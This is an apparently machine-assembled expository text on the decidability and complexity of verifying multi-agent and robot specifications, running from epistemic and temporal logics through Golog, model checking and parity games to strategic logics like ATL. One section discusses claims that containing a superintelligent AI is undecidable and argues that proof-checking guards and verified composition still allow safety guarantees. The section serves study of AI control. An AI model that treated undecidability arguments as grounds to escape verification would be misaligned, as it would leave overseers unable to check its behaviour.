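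When agents have perfect recall, each further switch from one agent's knowledge to another's adds an exponential to the time needed to work out what a specification implies. Halpern and colleagues count the switches with a measure called alternation depth. A formula that mentions only one agent's knowledge has depth 1, while K₁¬K₂K₁p has depth 3. The time needed is a tower of exponentials whose height is the alternation depth plus one. If a designer never goes beyond "the robot knows that the lift controller knows", the tower is fixed at three exponentials, so the problem is decidable but infeasible in the worst case.

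The bottom row of the table shows that extra assumptions can also make reasoning easier. With a unique initial state, no agent can distinguish any two runs at the start. If the agents share a clock and do not learn, they cannot distinguish the runs later either. All the agents then know the same things, so several agents are no harder to reason about than one. Few designers would want such agents, since they get no information from their sensors.

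### How a formula can describe an endless grid

The proofs of undecidability depend on the shape of the models. Van Benthem and Pacuit (2006), in *The Tree of Knowledge in Action*, summarize this as "Trees are Safe" and "Grids are Dangerous". The possible futures of a system form a tree, whose branches never rejoin. Rabin proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the tree of all finite event sequences, even in a language that quantifies over sets of points, which is why many temporal logics are decidable. Knowledge links points on different branches, and if agents have perfect recall, these links can turn the tree into a grid.

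Grids make it hard to work out what a specification implies because of the tiling problem. The problem is to decide whether copies of a finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can fill an endless quarter-plane, without rotation, so that touching edges always match. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, because tiles can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row of tiles represents the tape at one step of the computation. The colours on the upper edges pass each symbol to the row above, and the colours on the side edges move the machine's head left or right. The rows can go on forever exactly when the machine never halts.

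The remaining step is to write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given set of tiles t₁, …, tₖ can fill the quarter-plane. Van Benthem and Pacuit's formula has three parts. The first gives the histories the right form, the second forces them into a grid, and the third places tiles on the grid. The version here follows the same plan for two robots with a common clock and perfect recall.

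Each run serves as one row of the grid, and its successive moments are the squares from left to right. To move up a row, the formula uses a run that one of the robots cannot distinguish from the current one. Robot 1 links row 0 to row 1, robot 2 links row 1 to row 2, robot 1 links row 2 to row 3, and so on. A basic fact called *even* marks every other row, so that "up" and "down" are different directions. The formula makes *even* true at the start of row 0, and states that the following rules are common knowledge and always hold:

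- Rows: even → (X even ∧ ¬K₁ even), and ¬even → (X ¬even ∧ ¬K₂ ¬even). Each row keeps its mark, and at each moment the right robot considers a row with the other mark possible.
- Tiles: exactly one of t₁, …, tₖ is true at each point.
- Matching sideways: if t is true, then at the next moment one of the tiles that fit to the right of t is true.
- Matching upwards: if *even* and t are true, then K₁(¬even → one of the tiles that fit above t). For the other rows the rule is the same, with K₂ in place of K₁ and the marks exchanged.

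If the tiles can fill the quarter-plane, then the rows of the tiling, read as runs, satisfy the formula. Conversely, for each moment n in a model of the formula, the rule for rows guarantees a chain of runs, each linked to the next at moment n. By perfect recall, two runs that a robot cannot tell apart at moment n were also indistinguishable to it at every earlier moment. The links therefore hold back to the start, and the matching rules yield a correct tiling of the first n + 1 columns. The chain may be different for each n, but if there are correct tilings of every finite size that share a bottom row, then by König's lemma there is a correct tiling of the whole quarter-plane.

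This construction needs both perfect recall and common knowledge. Without perfect recall, a link at one moment implies nothing about earlier moments, so the squares of the grid do not close. If the formula has five nested knowledge operators instead of common knowledge, it can enforce the rules only in the first few rows. This is why adding common knowledge makes reasoning about several agents with perfect recall, which is already nonelementary, even harder.

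The formula can also require tile t₁ to appear infinitely often in the bottom row, which is written G F t₁ in LTL. Harel proved that this recurrent version of the tiling problem is complete for Σ¹₁, the class of complements of Π¹₁ problems. Satisfiability is therefore Σ¹₁-hard, and validity is Π¹₁-hard.

Other proofs use different machines for the same purpose. Aucher and Bolander used two-counter machines to prove that epistemic planning is undecidable. In epistemic planning, an agent looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal about what agents know, such as the lift controller knowing where the robot is.

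Limiting what agents can remember removes the grid. Van Benthem and Pacuit show that the logic is decidable again if each agent remembers only a fixed number of recent events and the set of possible events is finite. If the robot remembers only the last event, "the robot knows p" means that p holds at every point that follows the same kind of event. A formula can state this without the operator K, which leaves a purely temporal problem. A designer who accepts this restriction cannot reason about a robot that draws on its whole history, such as one that works out from a morning's observations which lift is broken.

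### Belief, desire and intention

Despite these results, some logics of belief, desire and intention (BDI) are decidable. *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1998) gives algorithms for a family of them, with complexity no higher than that of the underlying temporal logic. A BDI logic built on CTL is therefore in EXPTIME, and one built on CTL* is in 2EXPTIME.

The basic axioms of BDI logics link an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. One realism axiom, for example, states that everything an agent intends is also one of its goals. Introspection axioms state that an agent believes it has the goals it has and believes it lacks the ones it lacks. Dziubiński (2021), in *Modal context restriction for multiagent BDI logics*, reports that satisfiability for a single agent, without time, is PSPACE-complete with or without these axioms. The axioms only constrain how the sets of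 moments that represent beliefs, goals and intentions fit together. The realism axiom, for instance, requires one set to be contained in another.

Axioms that link an attitude to time are much more expensive. Consider this one:

K X p → X K p

Under one axiom, if the robot knows that the corridor will be clear at the next moment, then at the next moment it knows that the corridor is clear. For agents with a clock, adopting this axiom for every proposition amounts to assuming perfect recall. It also closes a square of the grid, because any point reached by a step in time followed by a step to an indistinguishable run can also be reached by taking the steps in the opposite order.

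Rao and Georgeff's basic logics contain no such axiom, so they allow a robot to hold a belief and drop it a moment later for no reason. A designer can still require the robot to keep one particular intention until it believes it has succeeded, because a single formula can express this. Only a general law about how all beliefs or all intentions behave over time brings back the computationally hard cases.

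Groups also make the problem harder, because common belief and mutual intention make satisfiability EXPTIME-hard, even in formulas that nest attitudes only two deep. Dziubiński reduces this complexity by limiting which attitude operators may occur inside which others. The basic limit reduces it to PSPACE, and a tighter one, combined with a limit on nesting depth, reduces it to NP. For logics without group attitudes, limiting depth alone is enough for NP. If the number of basic facts is also fixed, satisfiability can be checked in linear time, but with a constant that grows exponentially with the number of facts.

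Bulling and Hindriks took a similar approach to the linear-time version of BDI logic. They argue that some of the better-known agent logics are too computationally complex to use in practice, and they show how the complexity varies across smaller fragments.

Adding probabilities makes the problem undecidable again, even when the task is only to check a given model. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) defined a logic for requirements such as "the nurse will eventually trust the robot, with probability at least 0.9, to complete its delivery". Trust depends on everything that has happened between the two so far, so even a system with finitely many states has infinitely many histories to check. The general problem is undecidable, but they identify restrictions on the logic and the system that make it decidable or even tractable.

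### Programs that refer to any parcel

Almost every requirement so far has been about a fixed list of facts. A designer would rather write one rule for loading any parcel than a separate rule for each, and a first-order language allows this. Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig (2020) point out in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* that a first-order language needs a single schema for "put block X on block Y", while a propositional one needs n² − n separate descriptions for n blocks. By the same formula, a propositional language would need 2,450 descriptions to cover every trip from one room to another in a 50-room hospital.

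The situation calculus, which goes back to McCarthy, is a first-order language for describing actions. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Facts that can change take a situation as an extra argument, so Loaded(p, s) means that the robot is carrying parcel p in situation s. For each such fact, a successor state axiom specifies exactly when it holds after an action:

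Loaded(p, do(a, s)) ↔ a = load(p) ∨ (Loaded(p, s) ∧ a ≠ unload(p))

In words, the robot is carrying p after an action if the action loaded p, or if the robot was already carrying p and the action did not unload it. Other axioms specify when each action is possible and what is true at the start.

In the 1990s, Levesque, Reiter and colleagues developed Golog, a programming language that uses such a theory. Its programs contain sequences, tests, loops and choices, and can pick any object that meets a condition. The hospital's program might pick a waiting parcel, load it, go to the ward, unload it and start again. The programmer can leave some choices open because the interpreter uses the axioms to find possible actions. To verify such a program, the designer has to show that every run satisfies a temporal requirement, whatever choices the program makes.

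No algorithm can do this for all Golog programs. One reason is that the description of the initial situation may be an arbitrary first-order theory, and there is no general way to work out what such a theory implies. The problem remains even with a complete description of the initial situation. Suppose the robot has two shelves and an unlimited supply of parcels, and its program can put a parcel on a shelf, take one off, and test whether a shelf is empty. The shelves then work as two counters, and Minsky proved in the 1960s that a program with two counters can imitate any Turing machine. The halting problem therefore applies to this robot, as it does to one whose control program has unlimited memory.

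### Three ways to get an algorithm back

The shelf program needs room for any number of parcels at once. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi proved that verification becomes decidable if the action theory guarantees a fixed bound on how many facts are true in any one situation. The robot can still handle infinitely many different parcels over its lifetime.

The bound works because the axioms treat most parcels alike. Two situations that differ only in the identity of these parcels allow the same behaviour, so the verifier can reuse the names of parcels that have left the hospital. The verifier needs only enough names for everything in the current situation and everything new in the next. This reduces the infinite system to a finite one, which a model checker can search.

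Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, obtained a similar result for several agents working on shared business records, such as purchase orders. Their requirements can describe time and knowledge, and can use "every" and "some". The general verification problem is undecidable, partly because the databases can contain infinitely many different values. It becomes decidable if the number of values in the system never exceeds a given threshold and the agents' behaviour does not depend on which values these are. Even under both conditions, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete and therefore intractable.

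Under a bound, the hospital's designer must cap the length of the queue at the dock. The designer also cannot require that no patient ever receive the same medicine twice, since the robot would need a record of past deliveries that grows without limit. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that many applications stay within a bound anyway, because facts expire or the agent forgets old ones as it learns new ones. A robot that deletes its records after a week could satisfy the bound, but it could guarantee only that no patient receives the same medicine twice within a week.

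Claßen and colleagues restricted the language and the program instead of the number of facts. Their formulas may use only two variables but can also count, as in "every parcel is for exactly one bed". Each action has only local effects, meaning it can change only facts about the objects it names. The program may perform only actions from a fixed finite list. This rules out the shelf program, which picks from an unlimited supply. Claßen and colleagues also proved that dropping any one of these three conditions makes verification undecidable again.

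Each condition limits what the designer can express. With only two variables, the designer cannot state that if one room leads to another and that room leads to a third, then the first leads to the third, because this rule needs a variable for each room. Requiring local effects rules out an action that pushes a trolley and so moves everything on it. The designer could write a separate action for each possible load, or have the program move the items one by one, but these are the kind of workarounds that Doyle and Patil complained about.

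A third approach limits how a formula combines time with "every" and "some". In the monodic fragment of first-order temporal logic, which Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev introduced in 2000, a temporal operator may apply only to a formula with at most one free variable, that is, a statement about at most one unspecified object. The delivery rule for arbitrary parcels qualifies:

G ∀p (Loaded(p) → F Delivered(p))

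The F applies to a statement about p alone. The fragment still contains all of first-order logic, so it is undecidable. It becomes decidable when its non-temporal part is also restricted to a decidable language, such as two-variable first-order logic.

The reason for the limit is again that full first-order temporal logic can describe the grid, with objects as the rows and moments in time as the columns. Each object must keep the same neighbour from one moment to the next, which is written G ∀x ∀y (Neighbour(x, y) → X Neighbour(x, y)). Here X applies to a statement about two objects, so the formula is not monodic.

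The same limit rules out some perfectly ordinary requirements. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to deliver parcels in the order in which people requested them:

G ∀p ∀q (RequestedBefore(p, q) → (¬Delivered(q) U Delivered(p)))

The first-come, first-served rule applies the operator U to statements about two different parcels, so a designer who stays within the monodic fragment has to do without the rule or replace it with separate rules for named parcels. When Pnueli considered how much reference to time a specification language should allow, this same rule seemed to need four time variables.

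## Why is checking one finite model easier, and what makes it blow up?

Restricting the specification language can make verification decidable. So can restricting the system, so that the verifier checks one finite model instead of every program or every possible hospital. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that some restriction on the programs is unavoidable.

The theorem applies to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as answering 0 on every input. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. More exactly, let C be a set of partial computable functions, which are the functions computed by programs that may run forever on some inputs. If C is neither empty nor the set of all such functions, the set of programs that compute a function in C is undecidable.

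The proof turns any algorithm for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and let A be a program that has it. (If the endless program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any computation T, we can write a program that runs T and then, if T halts, runs A on its own input. This new program behaves like A if T halts and like the endless program if it doesn't, so an algorithm that could tell whether it has the property could also tell whether T halts. The same argument applies to agents, since a robot that runs T in the dock and then drives into the corridor without looking can break the corridor rule exactly when T halts.

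Rice's theorem therefore rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs. It does not rule out a proof that a particular program obeys a rule, such as the short induction for the cautious program. It also allows a procedure that sometimes answers "unknown", or one that is always right about a restricted class of programs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so a verifier can easily check that a program contains no command to open the drug cabinet.

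Even when designers choose the program and it is safe, a proof of its safety may not exist. For example, a robot could search for a contradiction in the usual axioms of mathematics and misbehave only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the robot is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem we cannot prove its safety from those axioms. In practice, designers can avoid writing such programs.

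### Is AI alignment undecidable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) conclude from these results that total containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. They prove that no procedure can determine in advance, for all programs and inputs, whether running the program on the input would harm people. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then does harm, much like the robot that drives into the corridor.

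The theorem is sound, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. A guard could refuse to run any program without a checked proof that it is harmless. If the definition of harm is right, this guard never lets a harmful program through. It also rejects some harmless programs, as the theorem implies every reliable guard must. Undecidability does not establish how many useful programs a guard would have to reject.

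Alfonseca and colleagues' argument is stronger when the AI can run any program it finds in its input. Even if the AI is a single fixed program, predicting its behavior is then undecidable, because no algorithm can do so for every input. A designer who wants a proof has to limit what the programs the AI runs can do, for example by denying them access to the motors.

In *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they point out that developers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations. They argue that alignment should come from the architecture rather than from a check afterwards. They also want every AI to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

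Building from verified parts is good advice, but it also requires a proof that combining the parts preserves the property. Suppose two robots each enter the corridor only when it is empty. If one is in the dock and the other in the ward, both can see an empty corridor, enter at the same moment and collide, even though each robot is correct on its own.

Verification remains undecidable even for programs that always halt, so halting helps less than the paper's title suggests. For example, a program could read a number n, run T for n steps, stop, and give a forbidden answer only if T finished in that time. This program always halts, but it gives the forbidden answer for some n exactly when T halts, so verifying it would require deciding whether T halts. A fixed limit on the number of steps, the same for all inputs, makes the problem decidable, because the program can then read only a limited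 part of its input and the verifier has finitely many cases to try. For a delivery robot, such a limit makes sense for each decision but not for the whole run, since the hospital wants the robot to keep working.

Real computers also have finite memory. With m bits of memory, a program that receives no input must either stop or start repeating itself within 2ᵐ steps, so in principle a search can answer any question about it. For one gigabyte, m is about eight billion. The problem is therefore decidable, but no computer could finish the search, so the verifier needs a much smaller model.

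### One model instead of all models

In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving* (1991), Halpern and Vardi made the general case for representing an agent's knowledge as a model and checking whether a given formula is true in it. Since McCarthy's advice taker, researchers had mostly represented that knowledge as a collection of formulas and used theorem proving to find out what followed from them.

First-order inference is undecidable, but a computer can check any fixed first-order formula in a finite database in time polynomial in the database's size. Formulas about knowledge are also easy to check. To check K ¬person in the ward, a model checker has to look only at the two states the robot cannot tell apart, not at any other hospital.

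However, a model must specify everything that formulas can leave open. Each independent sentence like "parcel 7 is for bed 3 or bed 5" doubles the number of states the robot cannot tell apart, so twenty such sentences produce about a million states. When information is this incomplete, model checking replaces difficult reasoning with a very large model. Halpern and Vardi's proposal works best when a compact model already exists, such as a floor plan, a list of parcels or the program itself.

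### Searching for a bad run

The standard method for LTL, which Vardi and Wolper introduced in the 1980s, looks for a run that violates the requirement. It translates the negated formula into an automaton that reads runs state by state, then searches for a run of the model that the automaton accepts.

The negation of the delivery rule, G(loaded → F(ward ∧ ¬loaded)), is F(loaded ∧ G ¬(ward ∧ ¬loaded)), which holds when the robot is loaded at some point and from then on is never empty in the ward. An automaton with two states, A and B, can recognise such runs. It starts in A and can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a state in which the robot is loaded, it may instead move to B, which represents the guess that this parcel will never arrive. In B it can continue only while the robot is not empty in the ward. The automaton accepts a run if it can visit B infinitely often.

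The model checker now combines the cautious program with the automaton. Each combined state is a pair, such as "dock, loaded, person" with B, so there are at most 12 × 2 = 24 pairs. A search from the start reaches 18 of them. Automaton state A occurs with all 12 program states, but B occurs only with the six loaded ones, because the robot becomes empty only by unloading in the ward, where B has no move.

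A finite graph contains an infinite path through B exactly when the search can reach a loop that includes B. Of the six pairs, only "dock, loaded, person" with B lies on a loop, because it can follow itself while the robot waits and the person stays. The path to this pair, followed by the loop, is the blocked run, which the model checker returns as a counterexample.

If the designer assumes that the corridor is clear infinitely often, the automaton must also check that assumption. It can do so by splitting B into two halves, one for when the corridor is clear and one for when it isn't, and accepting only runs that visit the clear half infinitely often. The remaining loop never visits the clear half, because a person is in the corridor throughout. The search therefore finds no bad run, which proves that the cautious program satisfies the conditional rule.

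The search takes time proportional to the size of the combined graph. For a formula of length n, the automaton may need about 2ⁿ states, since each one records which parts of the formula still have to come true. The total time therefore grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula. In 1985, Lichtenstein and Pnueli argued that this is acceptable in practice because requirements tend to be short and models large.

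LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, even though it is easy on the robot, because long formulas can make it hard. Suppose a cleaning robot has to visit each of 30 rooms exactly once and then park. A formula with one clause per room can express this. Checking whether any run satisfies the formula amounts to finding a Hamiltonian path, a route through a graph that visits every point exactly once, which is already an NP-complete problem.

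CTL avoids the exponential factor. Its algorithm works through the formula from the inside out and marks the states where each part is true. For example, AG EF dock means "wherever the robot goes, it can still get back to the dock". To check EF dock, the algorithm marks the four dock states, then the four corridor states, which have a step into the dock, and then the four ward states, which have a step into the corridor. EF dock is true in all 12 states, so AG EF dock is too. The running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, so the problem is in P.

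Model checking is easier for CTL than for LTL, although satisfiability is harder. A designer may still need LTL, because CTL cannot express that the delivery rule must hold if the corridor is clear infinitely often. CTL tools work around this by accepting such conditions separately from the formula.

### Ten robots and 121 million states

The computation needed in all these cases depends on the size of the model, which can grow very quickly. If k robots share the corridor, each can be in any one of three rooms, loaded or empty, and the person is in the corridor or not. This gives 2 × 6ᵏ states. If all the robots act at the same time and any number of them can fit in a room, there are 4 × 16ᵏ transitions.

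| Robots | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 64 |
| 2 | 72 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 432 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 15,552 | about 4.2 million |
| 10 | about 121 million | about 4.4 trillion |
| 20 | about 7.3 million billion | about 5 × 10²⁴ |

This rapid growth in the number of states is called state explosion. A laptop can store a list of the 121 million states for ten robots in half a gigabyte, at four bytes each. For 20 robots, the list would take about 50 million gigabytes. Adding detail to the model has a similar effect. Giving each of the ten robots a battery gauge with 100 levels multiplies the number of states by 100 for each robot, to about 10²⁸.

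The designer never writes these states down. Ten identical robots can be described by one program and the number ten, and even ten different programs would fit on a few pages. When complexity is measured by the size of this description instead of the full graph, model checking is PSPACE-hard even for a requirement as simple as never reaching a certain state.

A robot in a row of n rooms shows how a model can blow up. Each room has a lamp, and the robot can see and switch only the lamp in its current room. It moves left or right according to a fixed table that depends on its internal state and the lamp. This robot is a Turing machine whose tape has n cells. Any computation that needs only polynomial memory can therefore be written as a robot in a row of rooms, with a description of polynomial length, so that the robot reaches the last room exactly when the answer is "yes". With 50 rooms, the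 lamps alone have about a million billion patterns.

A compact description also removes most of CTL's advantage:

| Logic | Satisfiability | Model checking, full graph given | Model checking, compact description given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete, but linear in the graph | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete | In P | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete, but linear in the graph | PSPACE-complete |

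### How model checkers store and search less

Many large models have a regular structure, which model checkers exploit in several ways. Symbolic model checking stores sets of states instead of individual states, usually as binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts are stored only once. With ten robots, more than 120 million states have at least one robot loaded, but a diagram with ten tests describes them all. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) used such diagrams to handle systems with more than 10²⁰ states.

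The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. Suppose 20 robots each have their own trolley, and the set contains the states in which each robot's lights are on exactly when its trolley's are. If the diagram tests each robot together with its trolley, it needs about 60 nodes. If it tests all the robots first, it needs a separate node for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of robot lights, which is over a million. The middle digit of a product of two binary numbers needs an exponentially large diagram in every order, so symbolic methods struggle with programs that multiply.

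Bounded model checking, which Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids storing sets of states. The checker writes one propositional formula that can be satisfied exactly when a violating run of a given length exists, and passes it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver. Three bits describe each robot and one describes the person, so ten robots need 31 bits per moment. A search for a bug 35 steps deep, like the one in DynamoDB, needs 36 copies of these bits, one for each moment. That makes 1,116 variables, which is small for a modern solver. The formula must include the rules for every step too, but its length grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

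If the solver finds nothing, there is no bug within that number of steps, but there may be one later. A full proof by this method needs a bound large enough to reach every state, and for a 40-digit binary counter that bound is over a trillion steps. Later SAT-based tools therefore look for an inductive invariant, which covers runs of every length, as in the hand proof of the corridor rule. They work well when a short invariant exists and they can find it.

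Partial-order reduction helps when components act one at a time and mostly independently. If ten robots in the dock each load a parcel, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model checker can follow a single order through 11 states. The saving disappears when the robots compete for the corridor, since the order then determines which robot gets in. Partial-order reduction also does not in general preserve the truth of formulas with the operator X, because leaving out steps changes which state comes next. The corridor rule contains X, so the designer would have to reformulate it.

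If the robots are identical and the requirement treats all ten alike, the model checker only needs to count how many are in each of the six conditions, which reduces the 121 million states to 6,006. A designer can also merge states that are not strictly equivalent, but the proof may then no longer apply to the real robots. None of these methods changes the worst case, and the row of lamps remains PSPACE-hard whatever data structure the model checker uses.

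### Model checking as a game

LTL and CTL are both fragments of the μ-calculus, a more general logic that defines sets of states by fixed points. For example, EF dock becomes μZ.(dock ∨ ◇Z), where ◇Z means that some next state is in Z, and μ selects the smallest set satisfying Z = dock ∨ ◇Z. The marking algorithm for CTL computed this set by starting with the dock and adding states until nothing changed. ν selects the largest such set instead and expresses properties that may hold forever.

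Nesting the two expresses repetition. The formula νY.μZ.((ward ∧ ◇Y) ∨ ◇Z) is true in states from which the robot can visit the ward infinitely often. The inner part requires the robot to reach the ward after finitely many steps, and the outer part requires that it can then start over.

Model checking for the μ-calculus can be treated as a game between a Verifier, who tries to show that the formula is true in a given state, and a Refuter, who tries to show that it is false. A position consists of a state and a part of the formula. The Verifier chooses how to continue at "or" and ◇, and the Refuter chooses at "and" and □, which means "in every next state". If the players reach a basic fact, they check whether it holds in the current state and the game ends. If they reach a variable such as Z, they go back to the formula that defines it, so the game may continue forever.

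The Verifier wins an infinite play if the outermost variable that comes up infinitely often belongs to a ν, and the Refuter wins if it belongs to a μ. In the game for EF dock, the Verifier can move from the ward to the corridor and then the dock, and win by choosing "dock". A Verifier who moves between the ward and the corridor forever loses, because a μ lets the Verifier postpone that choice only finitely many times.

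This becomes a parity game once each position has a whole number called its priority. Positions for a ν variable get even numbers, positions for a μ variable get odd ones, and outer variables get higher numbers than inner ones. The Verifier wins an infinite play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. In the formula about visiting the ward, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1. A play that keeps returning to the ward passes through Y infinitely often, so the Verifier wins. The formula is true in a state exactly when the Verifier has a winning strategy from there. The number of positions in the game is at most the number of states times the length of the formula. Solving a parity game can also be translated into checking a formula on a model, so the two problems are equally hard up to a polynomial.

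### From quasi-polynomial to polynomial time

The winner of a parity game always has a memoryless winning strategy, which depends only on the current position. This strategy serves as a short certificate, because once it fixes the winner's moves, a computer can check in polynomial time whether the other player can still win. Such a certificate exists whichever player wins, so deciding who wins is in both NP and co-NP, and researchers suspected for decades that it might be in P.

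Early algorithms for parity games took time about nᵐ for n positions and m priorities, and later ones reduced the exponent to about m/3. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) reduced the time to about n raised to the power log m + 6. Its algorithm keeps a very short record of the play so far, which is enough to identify the winner if the winner uses a memoryless strategy. Quasi-polynomial time lies between polynomial and exponential because its exponent grows only logarithmically.

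The improvement matters most for formulas that nest μ and ν deeply. With two or three priorities, as in the ward example, the older algorithms already ran in polynomial time. Calude and colleagues cite a comparison by Friedmann and Lange in which an older recursive algorithm was the most useful in practice, despite its exponential worst case.

Progress after 2017 came from studying harder games. In a mean-payoff game, each move carries a reward, and one player tries to maximise the long-run average while the other tries to minimise it. A parity game becomes a mean-payoff game if each move from a position with priority p gets the reward (−n)ᵖ, because one visit to the highest priority on a loop then outweighs all the others combined. A stochastic game adds positions where the next move is random. These could represent a visitor who enters the corridor with a known probability, while a player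 still controls the porter. An algorithm for stochastic games therefore also solves mean-payoff games, parity games and μ-calculus model checking. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, listed all of these problems as not known to be in P, and noted evidence that the 2017 methods do not extend to mean-payoff games.

Van der Heijden (2025) announced a polynomial algorithm for parity games in *Attractors Is All You Need*, but this did not settle whether one exists, and papers from October 2026 still cite only quasi-polynomial algorithms. Quasi-polynomial algorithms for harder games also appeared that month. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes them for mean-payoff and stochastic games, and Soleymani and Farina (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*. The values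 of all positions in a stochastic game form the fixed point of a function, but applying the function repeatedly can take exponentially long to get close to that point. Their algorithm instead encloses the fixed point in a cube with one dimension per position. In each round, it finds a side in each dimension that it can move inwards while keeping the fixed point inside, which shrinks the cube to seven eighths of its width.

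Polynomial algorithms followed in November. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) solves games with k chance positions in time N raised to a power proportional to 2ᵏ, where N measures the size of the graph. This is polynomial for any fixed k, though the exponent doubles with each additional chance position. With k = 0, the result covers all deterministic mean-payoff games. The bound does not depend on the size of the rewards, so the huge numbers (−n)ᵖ do not increase it, and μ-calculus model checking is in P.

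On 28 November, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reported a polynomial algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information that does not require a fixed number of chance positions. Perfect information means that the players move in turn and see the whole position, which excludes games with simultaneous choices and games in which a robot cannot see through a door. Andersson and Miltersen had proved that, within this class, games about long-run averages, discounted rewards and the probability of reaching a target reduce to one another in polynomial time, so a polynomial algorithm for one kind of payoff gives one for the others.

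All these bounds are polynomial in the number of positions, but that number grows exponentially with the length of the designer's description, a problem called state explosion. For ten robots and a formula with five parts, the game can have about 600 million positions, and each additional robot multiplies this by six. If the input is the compact description, μ-calculus model checking is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the description's length.

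## What happens when several agents act on private information?

Robots on opposite sides of a solid door must each choose actions based on their own observations. This affects both what a group of robots can achieve and how much computation it takes to determine that. The polynomial algorithms of November 2026 do not cover this case.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express such group abilities. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a collective strategy that guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do. In each state of the model, all agents choose an action at the same time, and their combined actions determine the next state. Anything unpredictable, such as a person walking about, counts as another agent. ATL extends CTL, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on every future" if the group is empty and "on some future"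 if it contains every agent. As in CTL, a single temporal operator has to follow each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

A strategy specifies an action for every situation an agent may face. It may be memoryless, depending only on what the agent observes now, or it may use perfect recall.

### A winning move in every state, but no winning strategy

Suppose the delivery robot has to take a blood sample from the dock to the ward by moment 5, after which the sample is useless. A cleaning robot is in a storeroom that opens onto the corridor. At moment 1 it settles on a plan, which is to clean the corridor either at moment 3 or at moment 4, and it spends the rest of the time in the storeroom. The two robots must not meet in the corridor. In ATL, the question is whether this formula is true at moment 1:

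⟨⟨delivery⟩⟩(¬meet U delivered)

The delivery robot loads the sample at moment 1. If it sets off at moment 2, it is in the corridor at moment 3 and in the ward at moment 4. If it waits one moment, it reaches each room one moment later, which is still in time.

| | Cleaning at moment 3 | Cleaning at moment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot sets off at once | The robots meet | The sample arrives |
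| Delivery robot waits for one moment | The sample arrives | The robots meet |

At moment 2 the system is in one of two states, which differ only in the cleaning robot's plan. The delivery robot has a winning move in each. If the robots post their plans on a shared screen, the delivery robot can pick the right move, and the formula is true.

Without the screen, the two states look the same to the delivery robot. An agent can only carry out uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Each uniform strategy fails against one of the two plans, so the formula is false.

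Perfect recall does not help here, because the robot has observed the same things in both cases. Recall does matter for the waiting strategy. A memoryless robot gets the same readings in the dock at moments 2 and 3, so it either leaves at once or never leaves.

Whether the formula is true at moment 2, when the cleaning robot has already made its plan, depends on the definition of ability. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two. Under the objective definition, some uniform strategy has to succeed from the actual state, so the formula is true in both states, provided the robot can remember that it has waited. Under the subjective definition, the same strategy has to succeed from every state that a member of the group considers possible, so the formula is false in both. A designer who wants to rely on the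 robot needs the subjective definition, because the objective one counts a lucky guess as an ability.

The answer also changes if the cleaning robot joins the group. The formula ⟨⟨delivery, cleaning⟩⟩(¬meet U delivered) is true at moment 1 even without the screen, because the robots can follow compatible strategies without observing each other. For example, the delivery robot can set off at once and the cleaning robot can clean at moment 4.

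### From polynomial time to undecidability

The table gives the complexity of model checking for ATL and two logics more expressive than ATL. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in a given class in one step, and NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

| Logic | What agents observe and remember | Full graph given | Compact description given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | Everything | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
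| ATL* | Everything, with perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | Everything, with perfect recall | Nonelementary | Nonelementary |
| ATL | Part of the state, no memory | Complete for P with an NP oracle | Complete for P with a NEXP oracle |
| ATL* | Part of the state, no memory | PSPACE-complete | Complete for P with a NEXP oracle |
| Strategy Logic | Part of the state, no memory | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |
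| ATL | Part of the state, with perfect recall | Undecidable | Undecidable |

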